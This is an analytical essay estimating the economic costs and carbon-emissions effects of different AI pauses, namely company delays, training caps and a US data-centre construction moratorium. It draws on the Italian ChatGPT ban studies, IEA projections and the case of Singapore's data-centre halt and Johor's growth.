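On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban four weeks later, after OpenAI responded. Italians lost access to one finished product while laboratories elsewhere kept working, so the episode is better evidence of the cost of withdrawing existing AI than of the cost of a training pause.

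In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, before and after Italy banned ChatGPT. They subtracted the change in Austria and France from the change in Italy to remove anything that affected all three countries equally. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new software release fell by about half over the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. Italians also searched more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can disguise a user's location, and made more use of Tor, a tool for browsing anonymously. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought the time spent getting round the ban probably explained the lost output.

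The 50% figure is a poor basis for an estimate because it measures releases, which only about 2.4% of users made on a given day. Broader measures of the same programmers' output did not change significantly. A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. It found no systematic effect on experienced programmers' overall output, apart from small falls in routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban, perhaps because they had been wasting time on ChatGPT's errors. GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard remained available throughout.

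Both papers covered only a few days. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. It found that losing ChatGPT cut programmers' productivity by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. Novices lost the most productivity, which contradicts Kreitmeir and Raschky. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to show the effect because software projects run in cycles of design, writing and testing.

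The longer study is the better guide, though both studies measured activity on public projects, which is only loosely related to economic output. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out other limits of the short study: the ban was brief, some programmers bypassed it, and not all of them had been using ChatGPT. All three would make the measured effect smaller than the true one. AI in 2026 also does far more of a programmer's work than ChatGPT did in 2023, so a ban on using it would now cost more.

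There is also some evidence that people keep part of the benefit after losing access to a tool. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which call-centre workers handled chats faster during outages of their AI assistant than they had before they first used it.

### Krier's and Barnett's arguments for a larger loss

Séb Krier, an AI policy specialist, argues that the cost of a pause compounds because each year's technology builds on the last. Krier relies on a calculation by the economist Clancy, in *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, in which American income per person grows by 2.1% instead of 2% for one year, and growth then returns to 2%. The extra 0.1% is worth $90 a person, or $30.6 billion across 340 million people. Income stays 0.1% higher than it would have been, so the gain is $765 billion over the 25 years that the average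 American has left before retirement.

Clancy then adds the value of better health. If medical progress also speeds up by a twentieth for that year, life expectancy rises by an extra 0.005 years, or 1.8 days. Using a US government value of $282,000 for a year of life, this gain is worth $479 billion across the population. The total benefit of a tenth of a percentage point is about $1.2 trillion, and Clancy gets the same answer from a fuller model that includes discounting and future generations. A pause that slowed progress by that amount for one year would cost the same.

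The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on the loss lasting. Clancy compares the country to a runner who sprints briefly and stays ahead. A pause would be like slowing down, and the runner might later catch up. If the economy closed the gap evenly over five years, the lost income would be about $77 billion instead of $765 billion. The lost health would shrink less, because people who died in the meantime would not benefit.

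Matthew Barnett, who co-founded the AI start-up Mechanize, argues that stopping AI would be like stopping technology itself, and compares it to pausing electricity in 1880. If AI can substitute for human labour, he says, simple growth models predict growth at least ten times faster, and AI would then drive nearly all innovation. He is replying to advocates of a pause, who often say they support technology with the single exception of AI.

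In the Anthropic Institute's modest scenario, AI accounts for about a sixth of growth in the year to 2030 (0.4 of 2.4 percentage points). Its share is 63% in the substantial scenario and 87% in the extreme one. So Barnett's claim does not describe the economy of 2026, but it would hold if AI turns out to be as powerful as Barnett expects, and only once people use it widely.

One reply to Barnett is that growth would accelerate even if AI stopped getting smarter. The weaker form of this reply is more convincing. It holds that growth could rise by a point or more on existing models, and that a training pause would not take that away. The stronger form holds that models frozen at their 2027 level would still lift growth comfortably above 5% a year, as engineers adapted them to robots and other uses. That figure is hard to support. Anthropic's estimate for full adoption of current models implies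 growth of around 4%, and the economists and superforecasters in the Karger survey expected less than that by 2030 even with rapid progress. Robots also need training, which companies often do in simulations that use a lot of compute, so a pause that limited chips would slow robotics as well.

### How catch-up shrinks the loss

Chips, research results and experience of using AI would keep accumulating during a training pause, so later catch-up would recover some of the delay. The formula should use the delay that remains after this catch-up.

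If AI adds 0.5 percentage points to growth every year and a two-year pause removes that addition, GDP would end up 1% below the no-pause path. If the gap never closed, it would cost about $9.3 trillion over the thirty years from the start of the pause. If faster progress closed it evenly over the four years after the pause, the total cost would be just under $1 trillion.

The speed of catch-up therefore matters as much as the growth forecast, and for technology in general, catch-up is slow. Korinek and colleagues assume that ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, so an economy that has fallen behind finds its next ideas slightly more easily. With their figures, it would close about 3% of the gap each year, and half the gap would remain after 22 years.

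AI companies could probably recover faster than that, because much of their progress comes from using more chips, which they can stockpile. Suppose half of AI's progress comes from more compute and half from better methods. If companies kept buying chips during a two-year cap, they could recover nearly all of the first half soon after it ended. If small experiments produced half of the better methods during the cap, about a quarter of the delay, or six months, would remain. These shares are invented, and the result may be optimistic because companies learn from each generation of models how to build the next, and they might not be able to skip one.

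Catch-up also depends on spending. If investors responded to the cap by halving AI investment, fewer chips would be available when the cap ended. A construction moratorium would allow the least catch-up, since companies could install extra chips in the United States only in the space left in existing buildings.

### The loss from each example pause

The table combines the one-year costs with the shares that need new models, which are up to 30% in the modest scenario, 22% to 64% in the substantial one and 44% to 84% in the extreme one. Each figure in the table is a total for the United States, not a yearly loss.

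| Pause and remaining delay | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company delay, six months, no catch-up | up to $77 billion | $300 billion to $850 billion | $2.3 trillion to $4.4 trillion |
| Company delay, 9 to 13 days after catch-up | up to $6 billion | $14 billion to $61 billion | $110 billion to $310 billion |
| Training cap, two years, no catch-up | up to $310 billion | $1.2 trillion to $3.4 trillion | $9.1 trillion to $17.6 trillion |
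| Training cap, one year after catch-up | up to $155 billion | $0.6 trillion to $1.7 trillion | $4.6 trillion to $8.8 trillion |
| Construction moratorium, six months for all AI | $260 billion | $1.3 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

The figure of 9 to 13 days is Lifland's estimate of two to three days for Anthropic's six-week delay, scaled up to six months. This scaling is questionable because several companies would be waiting, and for longer. The true figure for the company delay is probably between the two rows, and nearer the lower one.

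The moratorium needs a different calculation because it would let training continue but limit the capacity for running models, so it could also delay gains from existing models. The six-month figure is a guess. The delay would be longer if data centres were already full, and shorter if companies rented capacity abroad.

In the modest scenario, the growth delayed by the training cap would be worth less than the spending that households and investors cut immediately, which came to between $390 billion and $1.2 trillion over two years before any recovery. The two are similar in size in the substantial scenario, and delayed growth is many times larger in the extreme one. Adding the fall in share prices would double-count much of this lost output, because shares would fall largely in anticipation of it. These totals also exclude the emissions that faster growth would have caused and the value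 of any risk that the pause reduces.

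## Work out the effect on emissions

Some of the growth that a pause delays would have burned fossil fuel, so a pause can cut emissions as well as output. Companies run fewer data centres, and a smaller economy uses less energy. Against that, a pause postpones whatever emission cuts better AI would have brought. The sum is:

change in emissions ≈ savings delayed − data-centre emissions avoided − growth emissions avoided

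A positive result means the pause makes climate change worse. Orrell, Thierer and Meserole based their argument only on the emissions savings a pause would delay, while many opponents of data centres look only at the emissions from the buildings.

Carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere, so the calculation can add together emissions from several years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, estimates that each trillion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45°C. A billion tonnes therefore adds a little under 0.0005°C. The world's energy system emits around 100 million tonnes a day.

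### What data centres emit

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes the most detailed projections. Its *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) projects that data centres worldwide will use about 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, around 3% of world demand, up from 485 in 2025. One terawatt-hour supplies roughly 85,000 American homes for a year. American data centres would go from 224 terawatt-hours to 426 over the same period. For 2035, the central projection is 1,193 terawatt-hours worldwide, with a low case of 942 if AI sells poorly and a high case of 1,637 if it booms.

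The IEA expects emissions from this electricity to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of power sector emissions. *The Energy and AI Nexus* (Singh, 2026), a set of slides for a United Nations symposium, gives a higher figure of up to 500 million tonnes, or 1.5% of all energy emissions, which implies a world total of about 33 billion tonnes.

The IEA's method explains which pauses would save electricity. It starts from shipments of servers and estimates the power each one draws:

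power = (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation + idle power

A server that draws 10 kilowatts at full load and 2 when idle draws 6 on average if it runs at half its capacity. The IEA then multiplies this by an allowance for cooling and other overheads, which averaged 1.38 worldwide in 2025, to get about 8.3 kilowatts. A company's total depends on how many servers it owns and how busy they are, not on whether they are training a model or answering questions. A training pause therefore saves no electricity if companies move the chips to serving customers.

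Harvard researchers modelled 403 of the largest American data centres from May 2024 to April 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Magnitude of U.S. data center pollution estimated as climate talks address AI* (2026). The sites used 82 terawatt-hours of electricity and caused 28.3 million tons of carbon dioxide emissions, more than Denmark emits, or about 0.35 tons per megawatt-hour. Francesca Dominici, the study's senior author, said the total was two to three times what earlier studies had found. The national total is higher, because these sites account for less than half of the electricity that the IEA attributes to American data centres.

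New sites could be dirtier than old ones. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, modelled how the grid would meet the extra demand. According to Dotson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Won't Solve Climate Change*, most of the supply would come from natural gas under current policies, but better policies could shift most of it to wind and solar. A modern gas plant emits roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour.

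The Financial Times made the highest estimate, that the 60 largest data centres leading American technology companies are building would add 101.5 million tons of emissions a year, according to Jalopnik's *Analysis Shows All Those Data Centers Under Construction Will Output As Much*. At Harvard's rate, emitting that much would take about 290 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. The IEA expects all American data centres together to add only about 200 by 2030, so the newspaper's figure is best treated as an upper limit.

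The emissions companies report are a poor guide to the emissions a pause would avoid. John Sterman, who studies complex systems at MIT, describes a technology firm that planned to run a data centre on carbon-free power from an existing nuclear plant. The plant's output did not grow, so other customers had to get their electricity from elsewhere on the grid, where coal and gas supply nearly 60% of the power. The firm reports no emissions from the data centre, but total emissions rise.

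Data centres pay for some clean power that nobody would otherwise build. By the end of 2025 their operators had agreed to buy electricity from 45 gigawatts of small nuclear reactors, up from 25 a year earlier, and according to the IEA, technology companies sign about 40% of all corporate deals for renewable power. A long halt in data-centre construction would take away those customers. The first small reactors are not expected to start up until about 2030, so a two-year pause would change this decade's emissions very little by delaying them, but it could slow the reactor industry later.

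### What faster growth would emit

A pause would probably avoid fewer emissions from data centres than from economic growth. MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026) reports simulations by Sterman and the researcher Jennifer Turliuk, who added AI to En-ROADS, a publicly available climate simulator. AI's own emissions add about 0.1°C of warming by 2100. In a scenario where AI makes the world economy 25% larger, warming by 2100 rises from 3.3°C to 3.6°C.

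Both results involve rebound, the extra energy use that follows when efficiency or growth makes energy-using activity cheaper or larger. People use more computing when it gets cheaper, so even a fourfold fall in the energy AI needs for a given amount of work barely changes the warming in En-ROADS. Rebound can also occur in a different activity. When Sterman asks students what they would do with the thousands of dollars a year that an electric car can save a household, many say they would take the family to Disney World, a trip that can cause more emissions than the car avoids.

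The IEA expects a smaller effect. It took an OECD estimate that AI will make the world economy 1.3% to 3.8% larger in 2035 and found that energy demand would be 0.9% to 2.6% higher. Energy demand rises less than output because most of the growth comes in services and in rich countries. In advanced economies, energy use per person has fallen 15% since the mid-2000s while output per person has risen by a quarter.

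If emissions rose in proportion to energy demand, they would be 0.3 to 0.9 billion tonnes higher in 2035. The actual increase would probably be smaller because some of the new energy would come from clean sources. SciTechDaily reports that wide use of AI across the American economy would add about 896,000 tons a year, which is negligible by comparison.

Most of the gap between MIT's result and the IEA's comes from their different growth assumptions. In the En-ROADS result, an economy 25% larger adds 0.3°C by 2100. If warming scales in proportion, an economy 3.8% larger would add about 0.05°C. A pause would avoid only the warming from the growth it delays. Spread over the three-quarters of a century to 2100, the extra 0.3°C averages 0.004°C a year, which is roughly what postponing the whole 25% gain by one year would avoid.

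Growth also doesn't have to bring these emissions. The IEA finds that energy policy and technology affect demand far more than an AI boom would. Sterman argues that with a meaningful carbon price and support for renewables, the world could still keep warming below 2°C while AI transforms the economy.

### How large the savings could be

The most ambitious peer-reviewed estimate, from *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025), is that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 in just three sectors, which together produce nearly half of the world's greenhouse gases. Nicholas Stern, an economist at the London School of Economics, led the British government's 2006 review of the economics of climate change. Several of his co-authors work at Systemiq, a sustainability consultancy.

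The market share of a new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills up. Stern and colleagues rated each clean technology on how affordable, attractive and accessible it is, using five grades from dark red to dark green. They combined the grades into a weighted score and matched each score to a point on the curve. They then estimated how AI would change the grades by 2035 and read the new market share off the curve. For electricity and cars, they also estimated how much more AI could get out of the equipment.

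| Sector | Emissions in 2023 | What AI would do | Saving in 2035, billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 15.3 billion tonnes | Forecast supply and demand, so that wind and solar produce up to 20% more from the same equipment | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | 8.7 billion | Find proteins that make substitutes tastier and cheaper, lifting their market share from 8–14% to between 18% and 50% | 0.9 to 3.0 |
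| Cars and other light vehicles | 3.2 billion | Fill more seats through shared travel, find cheaper batteries and place chargers better | 0.5 to 0.6 |

Stern and colleagues compare this with emissions of 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes a year from all the world's data centres. They multiplied three projections of power use by three estimates of the carbon emitted per unit of electricity, and assumed that grids would not get cleaner between 2022 and 2035. The IEA now expects 0.35 billion tonnes, just below the bottom of that range, which strengthens their conclusion.

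The savings are less certain. Forecasting raises wind and solar output mainly by letting grid operators switch off fewer turbines and panels, so a 20% gain is possible only if a great deal of power is going to waste. The meat and dairy figure varies by a factor of more than three, and its upper end requires substitutes to take as much as half the market within a decade. The baseline also depends on governments keeping the climate pledges they have announced, which many are not on course to do.

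Stern and colleagues leave out rebound and companies' use of AI in ways that increase pollution. They also omit effects that would make the savings larger, such as progress in one sector spreading to another or the use of AI to steer investment towards clean projects. The omission of polluting uses matters most, because oil and gas companies use AI to find and extract fuel more cheaply. Common Dreams' *Peer-Reviewed Study Exposes How Big Tech and Big Oil Work 'Hand-in-Glove' to Profit Off AI* describes a study that modelled AI raising productivity in both fossil fuels and renewables. In the model, world emissions rose by 0.47 to 1.8 billion tonnes a year. Will Alpine, the lead author, and his wife Holly, a co-author, are former Microsoft employees who campaign on this issue, so they have a position to defend, as Systemiq does.

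The IEA's estimate of the savings is lower, at around 1.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, according to Allianz's *Code, carbon, kilowatts*. It assumes that known uses of AI spread widely through the energy system. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) quotes the IEA as putting the savings at about 5% of energy-related emissions. Stern's total includes meat and dairy, which lie outside the energy system. Without them, it falls to about 2.4 billion tonnes, which is closer to the IEA's estimate.

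The IEA does not treat this case as a forecast and keeps it out of its main scenarios. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* draws on the agency's findings to show that take-up lags far behind the building of data centres. Energy companies told the IEA that a lack of digital skills was their biggest obstacle. Only 43% of the world's electricity meters are smart, and policies that open up electricity data cover 10% of consumption. In many countries regulated utilities earn a return on what they build, so they gain more from a new power line than from software that makes it unnecessary. The IEA also warns that rebound would cancel some savings, for example if people switched from public transport to self-driving cars.

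None of these obstacles is caused by weak AI models. A pause would delay emissions savings only where energy companies, farmers or drivers are waiting for better AI.

### Which savings need new frontier models

The tools that run grids and buildings today are mostly small and specialised. Many commercial systems for managing heating and cooling use machine-learning methods that predate chatbots. The IEA says such specialised models typically use many orders of magnitude less energy than frontier models, and that training a biological model takes a tiny fraction of the compute. The IEA's projected savings all come from applications that already exist. For example, a Chilean forecasting tool is up to 15% more accurate than the previous standard and helps the grid use more wind power. In Europe, software adjusts 1.5 million heating and cooling devices to reduce demand when the grid is short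 of power.

In *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026), a report for a group of environmental organisations, clean-energy analyst Ketan Joshi checked the best-known claims about AI's climate benefits. Most concerned what Joshi calls traditional AI. Only 26% of the claims cited published academic research, and 36% cited no evidence at all. Joshi found no case in which a consumer tool such as ChatGPT or Gemini had produced a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions. Joshi is critical of these claims, as the title suggests, but the report's division between types of AI matches the IEA's.

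By that division, the training cap would barely affect Stern's savings from electricity, shared travel and charger placement. Engineers could keep training forecasting models, because these are far from the frontier. The search for proteins and battery materials also relies on specialised models today, such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. But this is where frontier models are most likely to help, because a general system that can plan experiments and read the whole literature might speed up the steps that specialised models do not cover.

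Frontier research also improves the smaller tools. The transformer, the design behind most chatbots, has improved predictions of how new materials will behave, and methods from image generators have been used in robotics. A cap would leave those designs available but might delay the next one.

A training pause also will not stop oil and gas producers from finding fuel more cheaply if they already have the AI they need to do so.

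### Emissions now, savings later

AI's emissions come before any savings, even if it eventually saves more than it emits. Sterman and Turliuk (2026) call this a carbon debt. In *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, they argue that the extra warming would last for decades to millennia even if later savings offset the emissions. Melted ice in Greenland, for example, does not refreeze just because emissions fall.

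*Rapid artificial intelligence deployment increases near-term pressure on global carbon budgets* (Yassine Charabi, Communications Earth & Environment, 2026) estimates AI's carbon debt, meaning the emissions it adds before it begins to save more than it emits. The German blog post *KI und CO₂* gives the main figures. Charabi ran more than 10,000 simulations with different assumptions about energy supply, data-centre growth and how often companies replace hardware. In the median run, the debt reaches about 2.8 billion tonnes by the end of 2031. Running data centres accounts for around 70% of that total. Each year of delay in applying AI to renewable energy adds about 0.45 billion tonnes.

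*Why the Timing of AI Deployment Matters for the Carbon Budget*, a post by the research team, explains why the team studied timing. A tonne emitted today uses up part of the remaining carbon budget, the amount people can still emit before warming passes a given limit. A tonne saved by a future efficiency gain may come too late to keep warming under that limit. The team presents this as an argument for building clean power faster and says it is not an argument against AI.

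The 2.8 billion tonnes looks high beside the IEA's projections. If data-centre emissions double from about 175 million tonnes in 2025 to 350 million by 2030 and then level off, they will add up to about 1.75 billion tonnes from 2026 to the end of 2031, including emissions from data centres that have nothing to do with AI. Charabi's figure for running AI alone is about 2 billion. Charabi puts AI's current emissions at 33 to 80 million tonnes a year, so they would have to multiply within a few years to reach that total. However, the order of events Charabi describes does not depend on the exact size.

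At the COP31 talks in Turkey in November, the hosts launched a voluntary pledge to run data centres on clean power and disclose more about their emissions. Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, said there that "claims about future emissions savings cannot excuse rising pollution now", the Los Angeles Times reports.

Carbon debt makes a construction pause look better for the climate than a training pause. A construction pause reduces the debt directly, while the small models that forecast wind and sunshine keep running. A training pause doesn't change the debt if the chips stay busy with other work.

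### Fusion, materials and grids

Opponents of a pause can answer that the large savings will come from technologies that nobody has yet perfected, and from models much better than today's. Stern and colleagues cite an IEA estimate that almost half of the cuts needed for net zero by 2050 will come from technologies that are still prototypes or demonstrations. At one American laboratory, AI predicted the properties of battery materials 1,500 times faster than the standard calculation, and a search that would normally take years took a few days. One candidate material might cut the lithium in a battery by about 70%. A Google DeepMind tool has proposed more than two million new crystal structures, some of which could lead to better solar cells or storage. Researchers also use AI to help develop fusion reactors.

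New AI models could eventually lead to inventions that cut emissions by a large amount. If those inventions would cut 10 billion tonnes a year, and a pause delayed them by a year, the world would emit 10 billion extra tonnes and warm by about 0.0045°C. No source supports the 10 billion figure, which is close to a third of today's energy emissions. But an AI powerful enough to cause such a cut would probably speed up economic growth too. In En-ROADS simulations, delaying a 25% growth boost by a year avoids about 0.004°C of warming, which would roughly cancel the warming from the extra emissions.

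Dotson, an energy modeller at the Union of Concerned Scientists, disputes the premise, arguing that the world already has solar panels, wind turbines and electric vehicles. In Dotson's view, the main obstacles to using them are fossil-fuel interests and a lack of political will, which a discovery would not overcome. Dotson also compares two paths to zero emissions for the United States, and finds that waiting for a breakthrough and then cutting fast produces more than four times the total emissions of starting now.

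Dotson's claim about existing technology and the IEA's estimate about prototypes are compatible because they concern different decades. The cuts available before the mid-2030s come mostly from products already on sale, and a two-year pause in training would not delay those. Prototypes matter more later, in industries such as steel and aviation where clean methods are still expensive. Dotson's case is weaker there because political support depends partly on price. Dotson credits falling costs for the rapid spread of wind and solar, and AI that made clean steel cheaper would make it easier to win support for it.

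Sterman points out that a discovery also takes years to put into use, while engineers build a pilot plant, raise money and expand production around the world. If AI shortens the search from five years to one and the rest takes fifteen, the whole process falls from twenty years to sixteen. A pause that delayed the search by a year would still delay the later steps by a year, unless factories or investors would not have been ready for the result any sooner.

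### The net effect of each example pause

The savings and growth terms can use the same formula as the growth estimate, which multiplies the delay by the yearly amount. The table below is based on three assumptions.

Stern's lower figure for savings is 3.2 billion tonnes a year. If a tenth of that needs new frontier models, each year of delay would postpone 320 million tonnes of savings. The tenth is a guess, and no study has measured it.

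The estimate of growth emissions starts from 600 million tonnes a year, the middle of the IEA-based range. If a third of AI's growth needs new models, a one-year delay avoids a third of that, or 200 million tonnes.

For data centres, the gap between the paused and unpaused paths widens over the two years of the pause and closes over the next four. The training cap is assumed to cut data-centre growth by between a tenth and a half, the same range used earlier for lost investment. The construction moratorium stops all growth in American data centres, which would otherwise add about 40 terawatt-hours of electricity demand each year. The company delay avoids no emissions because the chips stay in use.

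Estimating the moratorium's effect requires two further guesses, because it affects one country and slows all AI there by six months. The guesses are that the United States accounts for an eighth of the possible savings and a quarter of the emissions from growth. As before, only a tenth of the American savings is assumed to be delayed, because small models need little compute.

All the figures in the table are totals in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide.

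| Pause | Savings delayed | Growth emissions avoided | Data-centre emissions avoided | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company delay, 9 days to six months after catch-up | 8 to 160 | 5 to 100 | about 0 | +3 to +60 |
| International training cap, one year after catch-up | 320 | 200 | 20 to 80 | +40 to +100 |
| US construction moratorium | 20 | 75 | 85 | −140 |

The training cap raises emissions by at most one day's worth of the world's total, while the moratorium lowers them by about a day and a half's worth, not counting any emissions that move to other countries' grids. Either would change global temperature by less than a ten-thousandth of a degree.

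For both training pauses, different assumptions could turn the estimated rise in emissions into a cut. The company delay would reduce emissions if less than 6% of the savings needed new frontier models, and the cap would do so if the share were below about 7% to 9%. With Charabi's savings of 0.45 billion tonnes for each year of delay instead of Stern's, the cap would cut emissions by around 200 million tonnes. Counting the fossil-fuel uses of AI would also lower the estimate for the cap. If a tenth of the increase that Alpine's team found depended on new models, the cap would avoid a further 50 to 180 million tonnes, enough to cancel most or all of the rise.

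If all of Stern's most optimistic savings from meat and dairy depended on new frontier models, the cap would instead add about 2.7 billion tonnes of emissions, or 0.001°C of warming. The climate argument would matter in this case, but it depends on AI-designed proteins winning up to half of the market by 2035.

The moratorium would raise emissions instead of cutting them if a shortage of compute delayed every American use of AI that saves energy, including the small ones. The delayed savings would rise to 200 million tonnes, for a net increase of about 40 million. A delay that broad is unlikely, because a grid operator needs few chips and could outbid most other users for them. If the Financial Times figure for new data centres is right, a two-year delay would avoid about 200 million tonnes from the buildings alone.

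The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023 that each tonne of carbon dioxide does about $190 of damage worldwide, which allows these results to be compared with the economic losses. At that rate, the moratorium would prevent about $27 billion of harm, and the training cap would cause up to $19 billion. Both amounts are small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars of output at stake. Even the 2.7 billion tonnes in the meat and dairy case would be worth about $510 billion, which is less than the lowest estimate of the growth that the cap would delay in the substantial scenario.

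The moratorium would also be an expensive way to cut emissions. If nothing replaced the lost investment, its two-year cost of about $640 billion would come to roughly $4,600 per tonne avoided.

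## Estimate how much production would move to other countries

The estimate that a US construction moratorium would cut emissions by 140 million tonnes assumed that none of the cancelled data centres would reappear abroad. Some of them would. The leakage rate measures how many:

leakage rate = activity added abroad because of the pause ÷ activity stopped at home

Leakage is production that moves abroad because of the pause, so a data centre that Malaysia would have built anyway does not count. An estimate therefore needs two projections of what would happen without a pause, one for the country that pauses and one for the countries that might take over its production.

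Production can shift to other countries even if no company moves. AI chips are scarce, so if American buyers stop buying them, buyers elsewhere get chips sooner or more cheaply and can build more.

### Leakage and emissions

Suppose a country stops data centres that would have used 10 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, from a grid that emits 0.35 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. Its emissions fall by 3.5 million tonnes a year. If 60% of the activity moves to a country whose grid emits 0.55 kg per kilowatt-hour, emissions there rise by 3.3 million tonnes (6 terawatt-hours × 0.55 kg per kilowatt-hour), so global emissions fall by 0.2 million tonnes.

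The emissions saving disappears when the leakage rate equals the home grid's emissions intensity divided by the foreign grid's, which here is 0.35 ÷ 0.55, or 64%. Above that rate, the halt raises world emissions. If the foreign grid is cleaner than the home grid, the halt cuts emissions even if all the production moves.

| Leakage rate | World saving if the host emits 0.55 kg per kWh | World saving if the host emits 0.10 kg per kWh |
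|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.5 million tonnes | 3.5 million tonnes |
| 30% | 1.85 million | 3.2 million |
| 60% | 0.2 million | 2.9 million |
| 64% | about zero | 2.9 million |
| 100% | emissions rise by 2 million | 2.5 million |

### What cheap electricity and labour would save

AI data centres would save little by moving to the countries with the lowest power prices and wages, because chips cost about the same everywhere and make up most of the total cost. Companies therefore have less reason to move production there than opponents of a pause often assume.

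The research group Epoch AI models a typical one-gigawatt American data centre, which costs about $8.5 billion a year when the price of buildings and equipment is spread over their working lives. It assumes that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that servers use 71% of their maximum power on average, and that cooling and other overheads use another 14% of that. The yearly electricity bill is 1 million kilowatts × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834, or about $590 million. The table combines this with two estimates from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, that servers account for 60% of the total cost and that all running costs come to $0.9 billion.

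| Item | Cost per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, including the AI chips | $5.1 billion | 60% |
| Networking, buildings and power connections | $2.5 billion | 29% |
| Electricity | $0.6 billion | 7% |
| Maintenance, staff, land, taxes and water | $0.3 billion | 4% |

A country that offered electricity at half the American price would cut the total cost by 3.5%. Labour costs matter even less. If a site employed 500 people, as Meta expects to in Louisiana, and paid each of them $150,000, wages would come to $75 million a year, less than 1% of the cost of one gigawatt. Bernstein's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* calls labour costs negligible.

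Cheaper construction can save more than cheaper electricity. JPMorgan estimates that building costs $7 million per megawatt in Malaysia and $12 million in Singapore (reported by Gupta in *Malaysia’s data centre pipeline beats neighbours, but Singapore will keep premium status*). Spread over time using Epoch AI's method, that difference is worth about $650 million a year for one gigawatt, slightly more than the whole electricity bill. But Singapore is one of the most expensive places in the world to build, so an American company that left Texas for Malaysia would probably save much less.

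### Time to power

Opening a site quickly matters more than any of these costs. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, models the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. It values an American site at roughly $10 billion. Opening a year late would reduce that value by $543 million, compared with $441 million if the price of electricity doubled and $338 million if the site lost state tax breaks. Delay costs more mainly because it postpones revenue, which reaches nearly $200 million a month once the site is full.

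They estimate that a typical project takes 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. Much of the difference comes from the wait for a grid connection. These are rough medians based partly on announced plans, and exclude the time needed to find a site and get permission to use the land.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues oppose a moratorium, but under their model, companies would have a reason to wait one out. An 18-month delay reduces the value of an American site by about 9%, and extrapolating to two years gives a loss of perhaps 11% or 12%. A company would lose that much by waiting, so it would move only if it could open sooner abroad.

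New foreign projects often could not open in time to replace American ones halted by a short moratorium. In most of the countries studied, a project approved on the first day of a two-year moratorium would open two to three years later. By then Americans could build again, and their half-finished sites would have a head start. Most of the leakage during a short moratorium would therefore come from foreign projects already under way, which could take more chips or expand.

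A moratorium with no end date gives companies a much stronger reason to leave, because a foreign site that takes three years to build may still open before the moratorium ends.

### Distance from users

According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel the 10,000 kilometres from Texas to Tokyo, while a model takes around 10 seconds to write a 1,000-word answer. Few users would notice the extra delay, so Zhang's argument that chatbots have to stay near their users looks weak.

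Zhang's objection is stronger for self-driving cars, video games and financial trading, and for software agents that exchange many short messages with a distant computer. A hundred round trips across the Pacific would add 10 seconds of delay. Laws that require companies to keep data in the country can also stop work from moving.

### Singapore's halt and the growth of Johor

Singapore, already a regional hub for data centres, stopped approving new ones in 2019 because they used so much electricity and water, and lifted the halt in 2022. In 2021 it had more than 70 data centres with a combined capacity of about 1,000 megawatts, according to the trade minister's answer to a parliamentary question (Gan, 2022, *Written reply to PQ on data centres*).

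Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, took much of the overflow. By 2026 it had 1,110 megawatts of data centre capacity in operation, almost level with Singapore's 1,118, according to figures from the property consultancy Knight Frank in TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens*. Fortune (2025) reported that Johor's capacity rose from 10 megawatts in 2021 to more than 1,500 in 2024, but that comparison is misleading because the 1,500 seems to include sites that had not been built. DC Byte (2024), a firm that tracks the market, gave the same total in February 2024 and said it covered everything from working data centres to early plans.

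The leakage rate depends on how much data centre capacity Singapore gave up. iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand* reports that the city added roughly 150 megawatts a year between 2015 and 2020. At that pace it would have added 750 megawatts in the five years after 2021, but it added about 120, a shortfall of some 630. Johor gained about 1,100 megawatts over the same period, which would make the leakage rate 175%.

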